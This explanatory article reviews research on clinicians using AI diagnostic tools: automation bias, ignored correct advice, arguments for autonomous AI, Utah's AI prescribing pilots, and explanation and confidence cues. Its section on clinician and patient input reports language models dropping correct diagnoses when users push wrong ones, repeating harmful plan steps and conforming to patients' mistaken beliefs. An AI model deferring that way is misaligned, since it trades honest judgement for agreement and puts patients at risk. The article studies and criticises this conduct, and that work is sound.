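Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from, judging the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. Scores averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the flawed set.

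Those averages include three cases where the flawed group received sound advice. If the whole difference came from the other three cases, the share of correct first choices in them must have fallen from about 90% to about 62%. Most physicians therefore probably still reached the right diagnosis when the recommendation was wrong. Some of them may never have seen the recommendation, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

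Twenty hours of training did not fully protect physicians in the trial from the AI's errors. Sánchez points out that the trial cannot show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken the course.

### Learning from patients that the AI is wrong

A doctor who follows one bad recommendation might still learn from the outcome. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this with 223 physicians in two online experiments. In the first, 105 physicians each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The classification was worthless because the drug worked equally well in both groups, with 70% of treated patients and 20% of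 untreated patients recovering.

The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but their average rating was 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

The physicians' own treatment decisions helped make the labels look true. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others, because more of the "highly sensitive" patients received the drug. A physician who kept a rough count of recoveries would have thought the AI was right. To find the error, she would have had to compare recovery rates among treated patients alone, which were about 70% in both groups (about 19 of 27 and 12 of 17). The label also led to about five fewer recoveries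 among the 30 "less sensitive" patients.

In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of one group and 37% of the other, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 when the correct answer was zero. Recoveries were now equal in the two groups, at about 21 of 30 each. But a physician who mainly remembered treated patients who recovered would recall about 16 in the first group and eight in the second.

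The physicians' view of the AI's reliability, which the researchers asked about only in the first experiment, had no significant effect on how often they gave the drug. Internet volunteers had behaved much the same in an earlier version that did not attribute the classification to an AI. Like Gaube's result, this suggests that people find it hard to unlearn any authoritative label. An AI can attach such a label to every patient in a hospital.

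### How a clinician's opinion changes the AI's answer

Errors pass from clinician to AI most easily when the tool is a language model, because the clinician writes its input. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured this on 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They gave each case to eight models in 21 configurations that differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did before answering. The model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. It then received the same case with a clinician's diagnoses and plan, and an instruction to do its own analysis.

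Despite that instruction, the answers moved towards the clinician's. The share of runs in which at least three diagnoses matched the clinician's list rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and the equivalent share for next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. When the list came from an expert and contained the right diagnosis, all 21 configurations included that diagnosis more often, by 20.4 percentage points on average. Much of that gain could be copying, because the list already gave the model the right diagnosis.

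The researchers also wrote lists of diagnoses that left out the right one, to imitate a clinician on the wrong track. When given these lists, the models included the right diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average than when they worked alone. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, but Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting had no measurable drop.

The misleading plans also contained harmful steps, which clinicians had graded by severity. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, and 29.6% in more than half of the runs. Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 11.1% at least once. A doctor normally gets one run per question, so the "at least once" figures overstate the risk that any single answer will repeat such a step.

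In another test, researchers took the clinician's role and disputed the model's diagnosis, arguing for the right one when the model had been wrong and for a plausible wrong one when it had been right. GPT-4o changed to the right diagnosis in 100% of the runs where it had been wrong, and to the wrong one in 97% of the runs where it had been right. For GPT-5 with reasoning enabled, the figures were about 27% and 6% to 7%. GPT-5 is therefore roughly four times as likely to agree with a doctor who is right as with one who is wrong, so its agreement is some evidence that she is right. GPT-4o's agreement is almost no evidence, because it agreed nearly every time. But GPT-5 also kept its wrong diagnosis in about three-quarters of the runs where the researchers argued for the right one.

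Clinicians' wrong diagnoses were sometimes less persuasive when they came with reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned a correct diagnosis in 42.9% of runs when the clinician gave reasons for a wrong one, but in 73.9% when she only asserted it. Lopez and colleagues suggest that the model may examine reasons critically but defer to a bare assertion because it comes from a clinician, though their experiments do not test this.

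Newer models have replaced all of these and could behave quite differently. GPT-5 became harder to sway as it reasoned more, which suggests that steering may weaken as models improve, but it also became harder to correct.

### Patients who have already decided

Patients can also steer a model. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, used one language model to play patients and six others to play the doctor, on 1,273 multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing material. In the ordinary version, the simulated patient gave a full and balanced account. In the biased version, the patient believed one of the wrong answers, stressed whatever fitted that belief and played down the rest, but left nothing out. After three rounds of conversation, the model playing the doctor picked one of four answers.

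Accuracy fell in all six models. GPT-4o dropped from 82.3% to 73.8% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 72.8% to 65.8%. GPT-3.5 fell from 64.0% to 25.0%, the level expected from guessing. None of these models is recent, and the larger ones lost much less accuracy.

In every model, more than a third of the errors matched the patient's belief. The researchers treat this as evidence that the models conformed to the patient, but exceeding a third is weak evidence on its own, and the fall in accuracy is more convincing. There were only three wrong answers to choose from, so random errors would match about a third of the time. The simulated patient had also been given the most tempting wrong answer, which the models could have favored even without the patient's influence.

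The loss of information in a slanted history probably explains only part of the models' drop in accuracy. When Zuo and colleagues gave the same conversations to a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, accuracy rose by about 10 to 39 points for most of the models, so the transcripts still contained much of the information needed for a diagnosis.

### When one guess looks like several opinions

Doctors value a second opinion because two people who reach the same answer separately are less likely to be wrong. Suppose a doctor is right in 80% of cases and an AI in 90%, with two possible answers and unrelated errors. They agree on the right answer in 72% of cases and on the wrong one in 2%, so an answer they share is right 97% of the time. That percentage falls if the AI sometimes repeats the doctor's answer instead of working out its own.

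| AI repeats the doctor's answer | How often they agree | How often a shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 74% | 97% |
| In half of cases | 87% | 87% |
| Always | 100% | 80% |

When the AI copies the doctor's diagnosis more often, the two agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the diagnosis is right. In the last row, the AI's agreement gives the doctor no new information. The doctor can't tell from the screen which row applies to her case, because the AI presents copied and independent diagnoses in the same confident prose.

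Copying in the other direction has a similar effect. In the knee MRI study, the radiologists recorded their first answers before they saw the tool's, and the tool's answers didn't depend on theirs, so agreement between the two was informative. The radiologists' first answers were right in 76% of cases overall, but in 92% (958) of the 1,041 cases where they matched the tool's.

Even without copying, the doctor and the AI sometimes make the same mistake, and their agreement then discourages a second look, which is called false confirmation. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Rosenbacke in which physicians judged the risk of recurring ear infections with an AI's help. When the AI agreed with a wrong judgement, almost no physicians changed it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors in the study. In the paper's own tumour-cell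 experiment, pathologists grew more confident when the AI's estimate was close to their own, and gave it more weight, even when both were wrong. Time pressure made them rely on the AI more overall but seemed to weaken this effect.

Clinicians can become more confident without examining the patient again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents reviewed their mammogram ratings after seeing an AI's output. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

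These effects can add up along a chain. Suppose a man with a swollen calf believes he has pulled a muscle. He describes it that way to a chatbot, whose reply supports his guess, and then tells his doctor the same thing. The doctor writes "probable muscle strain" and asks her own AI tool for a plan, and it returns one for a strain. A colleague who reads the notes would count several opinions that agree, but they all go back to the patient's first guess, and nobody has mentioned a blood clot.

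To keep their opinions separate, the clinician and the AI would each have to commit to an answer before seeing the other's. That is awkward with a chatbot, because many doctors naturally mention what they suspect when they ask a question.

### Do the experiments exaggerate?

All of these experiments used far more wrong outputs than a good tool would produce. The share of wrong outputs was 30% in the main part of Dratsch's study, 50% in the flawed arm of Qazi's and 47% in the eye-tracking study. Sánchez therefore warns against applying Dratsch's figures to routine screening, since overall accuracy depends heavily on how often the tool is wrong. With 12 wrong suggestions in 40, the inexperienced radiologists rated about 62% of mammograms correctly. If only one suggestion in 50 were wrong and they responded to correct and wrong suggestions as they did in the study, they would have rated 78.5%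 correctly, close to the 79.7% they reached with correct advice.

Reviewers tend to check a reliable tool less closely, so experiments in which the AI errs often may understate the share of errors that clinicians miss in practice. Harvard vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe noted in a comment published in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more of what they are looking for as it becomes rarer. He was talking about cancers, but the same may well be true of an AI's mistakes. If so, the experiments overstate how often patients come to harm but understate how likely a clinician is to miss a given error.

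Some wrong outputs are common in practice. Radiologists often have to dismiss false alarms, as in the earlier chest X-ray example, which may be why the breast screening readers handled them well, but they have very little practice with cancers that the tool has missed.

A second objection is that doctors paid to click through 60 invented patients may follow the label because no one can be harmed, whereas in real care the patient is in front of them. Evidence from real care is thinner and mixed. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of ECG machines that had wrongly printed "atrial fibrillation". Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unneeded drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. That acceptance rate is well below the 55% to 80% in the mammography experiment, but these were real patients, and the clotting drugs can cause serious bleeding.

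*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, reported a more reassuring result. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's assessments from the notes of doctors who had not, so it seems unlikely that doctors copied the assessments wholesale. But the test compares whole groups of notes and would probably miss a doctor who adopted a wrong assessment once in 50 patients.

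The third objection is that following a tool that is usually right can be sensible, even when it sometimes leads to a mistake. If a clinician is right 76% of the time and an AI is right 95% of the time, again with two possible answers and unrelated errors, they will disagree in 266 of 1,000 cases. A clinician who always defers to the AI will correct 228 of her own mistakes and abandon 38 right answers. Someone who looked only at those 38 cases would conclude that she had automation bias, even though deferring was a very good policy.

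This objection is largely right about counts of pattern 100, including the pathologists' 7%, because those counts can include reasonable decisions to follow the AI that turned out wrong, as well as biased ones. It applies less to the mammography study, where the supposed AI was right on only 28 of the last 40 mammograms (70%). Following it was a poor choice, although the radiologists could hardly have known that after ten correct suggestions in a row. The objection applies least to Vinas's physicians, who had no evidence that the classification was accurate and up to 60 outcomes suggesting that it was not. They may have assumed that somebody had already validated the AI, as clinicians do with most hospital equipment.

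Even when deferring to the AI is the best policy, the AI's error still reaches the 38 patients, and the clinician's signature on their records does not mean that the clinician judged their cases independently.

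## Correct advice left unused, and the case for letting the tool act alone

Clinicians also reject or ignore correct AI output, which is the opposite mistake to automation bias. This under-reliance attracts less attention than following a harmful suggestion, because the patient gets the care the clinician would have given anyway, but it can do more harm. In the knee MRI study, radiologists rejected correct advice about eleven times as often as they gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

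Suppose an AI tool would correctly suggest testing a breathless patient for a blood clot in the lung. The doctor may never open the tool. She may open it, skim eight suggestions and leave the clot test out of her plan without deciding against it. Or she may consider the test and reject it as unnecessary. The patient goes untested in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Making the tool easier to open, for example, won't help when the doctor has read the suggestion and disagrees with it.

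### Doctors who stop opening the tool

Software logs make it easy to see who never opens a tool. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week *Nature Medicine* study of SHAKED, a decision-support system that runs on several language models. The study covered 1,138 patients in a busy emergency department, where one unit had the system and a parallel unit did not. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study.

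Each extra hour on shift cut the odds that a physician would open the system by 28% (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). At that rate, a physician with a 70% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 39% chance after four hours and a 14% chance after eight.

Yesil attributes the decline in use to fatigue. Tiredness or a filling waiting room could well explain the decline within a shift, but not the decline over four weeks, unless shifts became longer or busier. The novelty may have worn off. Doctors may also have learned which patients the system helped with, since their odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations. If so, some of the decline reflected good judgement rather than under-reliance. Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units, but this is only weak reassurance because a missed diagnosis doesn't necessarily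 lengthen a stay.

### Using the tool without gaining much from it

Getting doctors to open the tool is not enough. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. All of them could use their normal resources, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps.

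The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Transcripts were available for 22 of the 25 physicians with access to GPT-4, and all 22 had used it.

Some of the physicians probably read excellent advice and ignored it, but we can't tell from the trial how many. The researchers had refined the prompt for GPT-4 working alone, whereas the physicians wrote their own questions and may have got worse answers. The scoring also gave no points for blank entries, which favours a model that fills in every box over a doctor who leaves some blank because the answers seem obvious.

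### What doctors left out of their plans

Wu and colleagues got closer to the cause by comparing the AI's suggestions with what the physicians then wrote. They used NOHARM, the benchmark that produced the severe-harm rates given earlier.

The researchers began with 4,356 written questions that primary care doctors had sent to Stanford specialists. Three physicians selected 149 and altered details to protect the patients' identities. Specialists then approved 100 of these cases, ten in each of ten specialties. Eight language models proposed sensible and harmful actions for every case, which left 4,249 actions for the expert panel to rate after duplicates were merged. An error counted as severe only if all three raters called it severe.

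One case involves a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma who had a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. The reaction has passed, and she wants to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, and the automatic grader found no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to dampen any reaction, which the researchers present as the weaker answer.

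For the human part of the study, 101 generalist physicians each wrote plans for six of the 100 cases. They did two with ordinary references and no AI, two with a chat window to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including AI. The researchers varied the order and compared each physician's plans across the three conditions. The same grader scored the physicians' plans and the AI systems' answers.

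Physicians wrote modestly better plans when they had access to AI, through either the supplied chat window or a tool of their choice, but they still scored below many AI systems alone. Part of the reason is that some never used it. The chat logs cover 222 cases handled by 72 of the 101 physicians, so more than a quarter apparently never sent the assistant a message. Those who did averaged 1.8 messages per case, and sending more was not associated with better plans.

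The gap between plans written with and without AI was larger when the researchers compared doctors who actually used the AI with those who didn't. That comparison is less reliable because doctors choose when to consult the AI, and those who consult it on every case may also be more careful.

The transcripts show that the other part of the reason is that physicians often left out appropriate actions GPT-5.4 had suggested. Physicians also included appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had missed.

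It is hard to say how many of these omissions were mistakes. The grader judged unstated advice as strictly for physicians as for the models, but the physicians had little reason to write down every item because no patient was waiting for the plan.

### If the doctor had copied everything

Wu and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if each physician had kept their own plan and added every recommendation GPT-5.4 made. The combined plans scored higher than both the physicians' own plans and GPT-5.4's advice in those conversations.

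The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either one is low. Inappropriate actions lower precision, and omissions lower recall. The researchers also weighted actions by severity in the ratio 1:8:24, so missing one severe action lowers the score as much as missing 24 mild ones.

A simplified case, in which every action counts equally, shows how a doctor and an AI together can do better than either alone. Suppose a patient needs ten actions. The doctor lists five of them and the AI lists seven, with four in common. Each also lists one inappropriate action.

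| Plan | Needed actions included | Inappropriate actions | Precision | Recall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 5 | 1 | 83% | 50% | 63% |
| AI | 7 | 1 | 88% | 70% | 78% |
| Both combined | 8 | 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The combined plan contains both inappropriate actions, but it gains more from the extra needed one. If the doctor had listed two inappropriate actions, the combined plan would have scored 76%, below the AI alone. In the study, the physicians' additions were good enough that the combined plans scored higher than the AI alone.

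A doctor could get this result by following the rule "add everything", without knowing who is right. The knee MRI pairs, by contrast, could have reached 95% only by settling every disagreement correctly. But the rule works only when the actions are compatible. If the doctor would continue nivolumab and the AI would stop it, somebody has to choose between them.

The calculation probably also makes the rule look better than it is. The raters considered harm to the patient but not cost, so a plan loses few points for an unnecessary but harmless blood test, even though a patient might object to having several. The combined plans beat GPT-5.4 when physicians prompted it with their own brief questions, but they might not beat the best AI system given the whole case and a careful prompt.

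### The argument for removing the doctor

If the AI alone makes better decisions than a doctor using it, patients might be better off if the AI decided alone. Emanuel and colleagues (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, argue for this in medicine's cognitive work, as opposed to physical procedures. They disagree with Robert Wachter, one of the critics of clinician vigilance quoted earlier, who predicts that AI-aided physicians will provide the best care while AI-only care becomes the "economy class".

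According to Medical Economics, their evidence includes the meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger of the two. Epocrates reports that they expect autonomous AI in some clinical workflows by 2030, though insurers have no payment category for care without a clinician.

The seven clinical datasets support letting the tool act alone for some tasks and not for others. Accepting every output would have made the knee MRI dyad more accurate, but the spinal X-ray dyad about ten percentage points less accurate. AI has improved a great deal since those experiments, which moves more tasks towards the MRI result, but a hospital still has to find out whether its own task is more like the MRI task or the X-ray task.

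When an AI tool acts without a doctor, a second AI can still check its work. Wu and colleagues tested such teams on the NOHARM cases. Answers reviewed by a different model scored 2.6 percentage points higher on average than answers reviewed by the model that wrote them, probably because different models make partly different mistakes. But the reviewer had to be a strong model, and some combinations did no better than the best single model.

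John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, took the opposite view in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). He said "physicians have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in the emergency room. Most people would say no, but chest pain favors his argument because the patient needs an examination, an ECG and possibly a procedure within minutes. The example doesn't settle who should make less urgent decisions, such as which acne cream to use.

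Price (2026), a law professor, reaches a similar conclusion in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*. His argument doesn't depend on the AI being better than a specialist, because he is also thinking of patients who can't see one. He told the University of Michigan Law School that "you just lost the value of the tool" if it does an ophthalmologist's job but only works when an ophthalmologist checks it.

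The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises his proposals. Where clinicians stay in the loop, hospitals should give them a clear and limited job, such as explaining results to patients, and support them in doing it. In the longer term, regulators should test tools with minimal clinician oversight in places where little expertise is available. After approval, experts would audit random samples of the tool's decisions, instead of a doctor having to catch each error.

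The comparison with doing nothing matters most for Price's patients. If nobody else will answer the question, even the weakest system in the NOHARM comparison has less potential for severe harm than no advice. But few patients have only those two options. Many would see a generalist or wait two months for the specialist, so the systems should be compared with those alternatives.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

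Utah is testing something close to this. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there in which an AI tool issues first prescriptions for acne to adults, using facial images and answers to structured questions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the tool prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions afterwards, each day. After that, physicians check a sample each week.

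The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes stricter entry conditions and less frequent checks. Two physicians must approve every prescription at first. To advance, a tool needs at least 95% agreement with physicians and must not have missed any case its rules should have blocked. Reviews then become weekly, and later monthly on at least 10% of prescriptions. A severe adverse event sends the tool back to full review.

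When clinicians review a decision only after the tool has acted, they and the tool no longer form a dyad for that decision. A licensed physician's name still goes on the prescription, but the tool's standalone performance determines what the patient gets.

The thresholds may be a weaker measure of that performance than they seem. A physician who approves a prescription has seen the tool's choice first, so automation bias can raise the agreement rate. It may also have inflated Nolla's own figure, that clinicians agreed with over 96% of its recommendations. The patient samples are also small. If the tool made a serious error in one patient out of 1,000, the first 100 patients would include no such error about 90% of the time, and a run of 500 would include none about 61% of the time. Later, with only a 10% sample reviewed, nine out of ten errors would escape review unless somebody reported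 them.

The main protection for patients is the narrowness of the task. The tool can choose only from approved skin treatments such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid, and it must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. A wrong choice within those limits will usually mean irritated skin or a few wasted weeks. This seems a sensible place to begin, but success here would be little evidence that an AI could safely adjust heart drugs.

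Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, separately questioned, in comments to ASCO AI in Oncology, whether the tool is a medical device that needs FDA review. A state can waive its own rules but not federal requirements such as this.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions, met more resistance. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot and complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every refill requires a fresh assessment of dose, side effects and new drug interactions, and that patients might otherwise stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

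The state refused, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal, and that the AI itself had to ask about side effects and interactions and refer complicated cases. This answered the board's worry about the first phase but not about the later ones, when physicians would no longer approve renewals in advance. The state has since required Doctronic to complete 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines, rather than 250 in total, before leaving the first phase.

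The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that reviewers had rated the incidents to date as carrying between no risk and minor-to-moderate risk. Those ratings come from a system in which a physician approves each renewal, a step Utah plans to remove.

### What the scores leave out

A patient who wants to renew her prescription for the blood pressure drug lisinopril should have her blood pressure checked. Doctronic's system can't measure it, as a commentator in Drug Topics (2026) pointed out, but her pharmacist can. If she owns a home monitor, she can type in a reading. Otherwise, the AI has to either renew the drug without knowing whether it works or refer her to someone who can check.

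This problem doesn't show up in benchmarks because a clinician has already examined the patient. In the NOHARM cases, a primary care doctor had seen the patient, decided which findings mattered and written the question. The researchers then added information where a case was unclear. Goh's cases also came with the history, examination findings and test results. In these studies, "AI alone" therefore means an AI that starts after a clinician has done much of the work. If patients describe their own cases instead, the slanted accounts that lowered accuracy in Zuo's simulations become more likely.

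The same design also puts the physicians at a disadvantage. In both trials, they had never met the patients and had only the text that the AI could read too. In ordinary practice, a doctor who knows that ibuprofen once made her patient bleed can add that to the AI's advice. The trials are good evidence about reasoning from a written case, but they probably underestimate what a family doctor contributes in her own clinic.

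Patients' wishes are also hard to score. The woman with melanoma wanted to continue her treatment. The experts' scale measures whether the expected benefit of an action outweighs its expected harm. That is the right way to judge whether another infusion is dangerous, but it can't show how much risk she would accept for a chance of living longer. An AI could ask her, but a score based on a fixed list of actions wouldn't show whether it took her answer into account.

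The most serious gap is in the evidence on rare, severe errors. One hundred cases can't rule out a dangerous failure that occurs once in 1,000 patients, and an average score can hide a type of patient for whom the tool often fails. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, cite a benchmark in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, rated 51.6% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were. A tool could do that and still answer routine questions very well. Real patients present many irrelevant details, such as an unrelated item in the medical history, and Wu and colleagues also found that every model they tested did worse when they changed such details.

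Rare severe errors are a reason to require more cases before removing the doctor from tasks where one error can kill. They are not a reason to reject autonomy everywhere, because human doctors make them too. Public Citizen, a US consumer group, objects that pilots like Utah's make human review "episodic rather than continuous". That may be acceptable for acne cream, but with a blood thinner, an audit that finds an error a month later is too late to protect the patient.

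Most of these gaps are reasons to keep a clinician who supplies information, which is a different job from approving the AI's output. In Wu's calculation, physicians helped by adding actions the AI had missed and did harm by leaving out actions it had suggested. A clinic could therefore let the AI's suggestions stand by default, and ask the doctor to add what she knows and strike out only what she has a reason to reject. More of the AI's harmful suggestions would get through. That could be a good trade for a system whose severe errors are mostly omissions, and a bad one for a system that often recommends dangerous drugs.

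## Explanations, confidence signals and the order of judgement

A doctor who rejects only the AI suggestions she has reason to reject needs a way to identify them. Designers have tried showing her the tool's reasons, telling her how far to trust each output, and controlling when she sees the output. The experiments described here all used written cases, stored images or simulated patients, so they show how clinicians decide under test conditions but not whether patients do better.

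### Reasons that should expose an error

An explanation can expose a mistake if the reason is easier to check than the conclusion. Suppose a tool reports pneumonia and highlights the part of the X-ray that most affected its score. If the highlight is on the patient's shoulder, the radiologist can tell that something is wrong before working out the diagnosis.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this idea with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw two cases without AI and six with it. In three of those six, the predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which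 colour the areas of the X-ray that most influenced the model.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference of 2.3 points had a 95% confidence interval of −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have had no effect or prevented more than half of the loss.

The models had obvious faults. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, with a heatmap that highlighted their low bone density. A heatmap shows which area of an image affected the prediction, but not what in that area affected it, so a clinician who saw colour over the ribs could easily have assumed that it referred to the lung behind them.

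Heatmaps may not add much to good predictions either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain MRI scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

Language models can explain their answers in words. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 published cases from a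 short description and one or two images.

| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% CI) | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on list) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation that came with the wrong diagnosis was itself correct.

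Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists notice and correct the model's errors. The table supports this when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list of five, but not when it is compared with the single diagnosis. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with full reasoning as with a single diagnosis and hardly any reasoning. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly because GPT-4 was right in one more case out of 20 when it reasoned step by step, and because radiologists followed its correct diagnoses somewhat more often.

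In one analysis, the researchers included only cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Radiologists got 94.0% of these right with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the single diagnosis, and the reasoning had no significant advantage. The reasoning still had an advantage in another analysis, which adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The format probably matters, but GPT-4 made only four to seven errors in each format, too few to establish why.

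The poor result for the list is surprising, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so the reader stops considering others.

Explanations also take time to read. The single diagnosis averaged 63 words and the step-by-step reasoning 189, so over forty cases a radiologist given the reasoning would have about 5,000 more words to read. The radiologists in the study had no time limit.

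### When the reason persuades

An explanation can mislead a clinician who checks the reason, finds it accurate, and takes that as proof that the answer is right. For example, the AI may accurately describe a medical guideline that doesn't apply to the patient.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries 16 multiple-choice questions each. After answering each question, the physicians saw a language model's answer and its cited sources, rated whether each source supported the model's answer, and then kept or changed their own. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the effect of the advice depended heavily on the sources.

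| | Adopted correct advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one source seemed to support the AI | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| No source seemed to support the AI | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Trusting the sources was still a good policy on average. In the first row, the AI was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements (84%), and by switching to its answer, physicians corrected 93 mistakes and made 15 new ones.

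The second row may show the larger missed opportunity. The AI was right in 50 of the 75 disagreements where its answer had no apparent support, yet physicians adopted its correct answer in only 17 of those 50. If accuracy is all that counts, they were too suspicious of unsupported answers. A hospital that cares most about preventing new errors would worry more about the 15.

The study can't show how many of those 15 errors the sources caused. Every physician saw sources, so there is no comparison with the same wrong answers presented alone. A physician who already found an answer convincing may also have judged its sources generously, despite being told to rate the two separately. However, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, also found over-reliance in some studies where explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

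### A traffic light on each recommendation

A doctor can't check every recommendation closely. A confidence signal is meant to help her focus on the ones most likely to be wrong, without requiring her to follow the reasoning behind them.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to their trial of flawed AI advice. In the study, 72 physicians with AI training received six written cases and could choose to read ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Half the physicians also saw two cues: ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and a confidence rating for each case, with a red, orange or green light.

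Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points in each. In the earlier trial, flawed advice lowered physicians' scores by 14.0 points, so the cues may offset about half of such a loss. This comparison is rough because the two trials used different models and physicians.

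The trial tested the two cues together, so it can't separate their effects. The light seems the more useful of the two because it can signal when a doctor should be careful. The benchmark figure is the same for every case, so it can only make her more or less careful in general.

The light came from three language models, listed in the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Each rated its confidence in the recommendation, and the software averaged the ratings. The plan was to show red if the average fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between. One model's low rating could therefore be enough to turn the light red and warn the doctor. With a benchmark accuracy of 90%, for example, ratings of 95%, 95% and 60% would average 83%.

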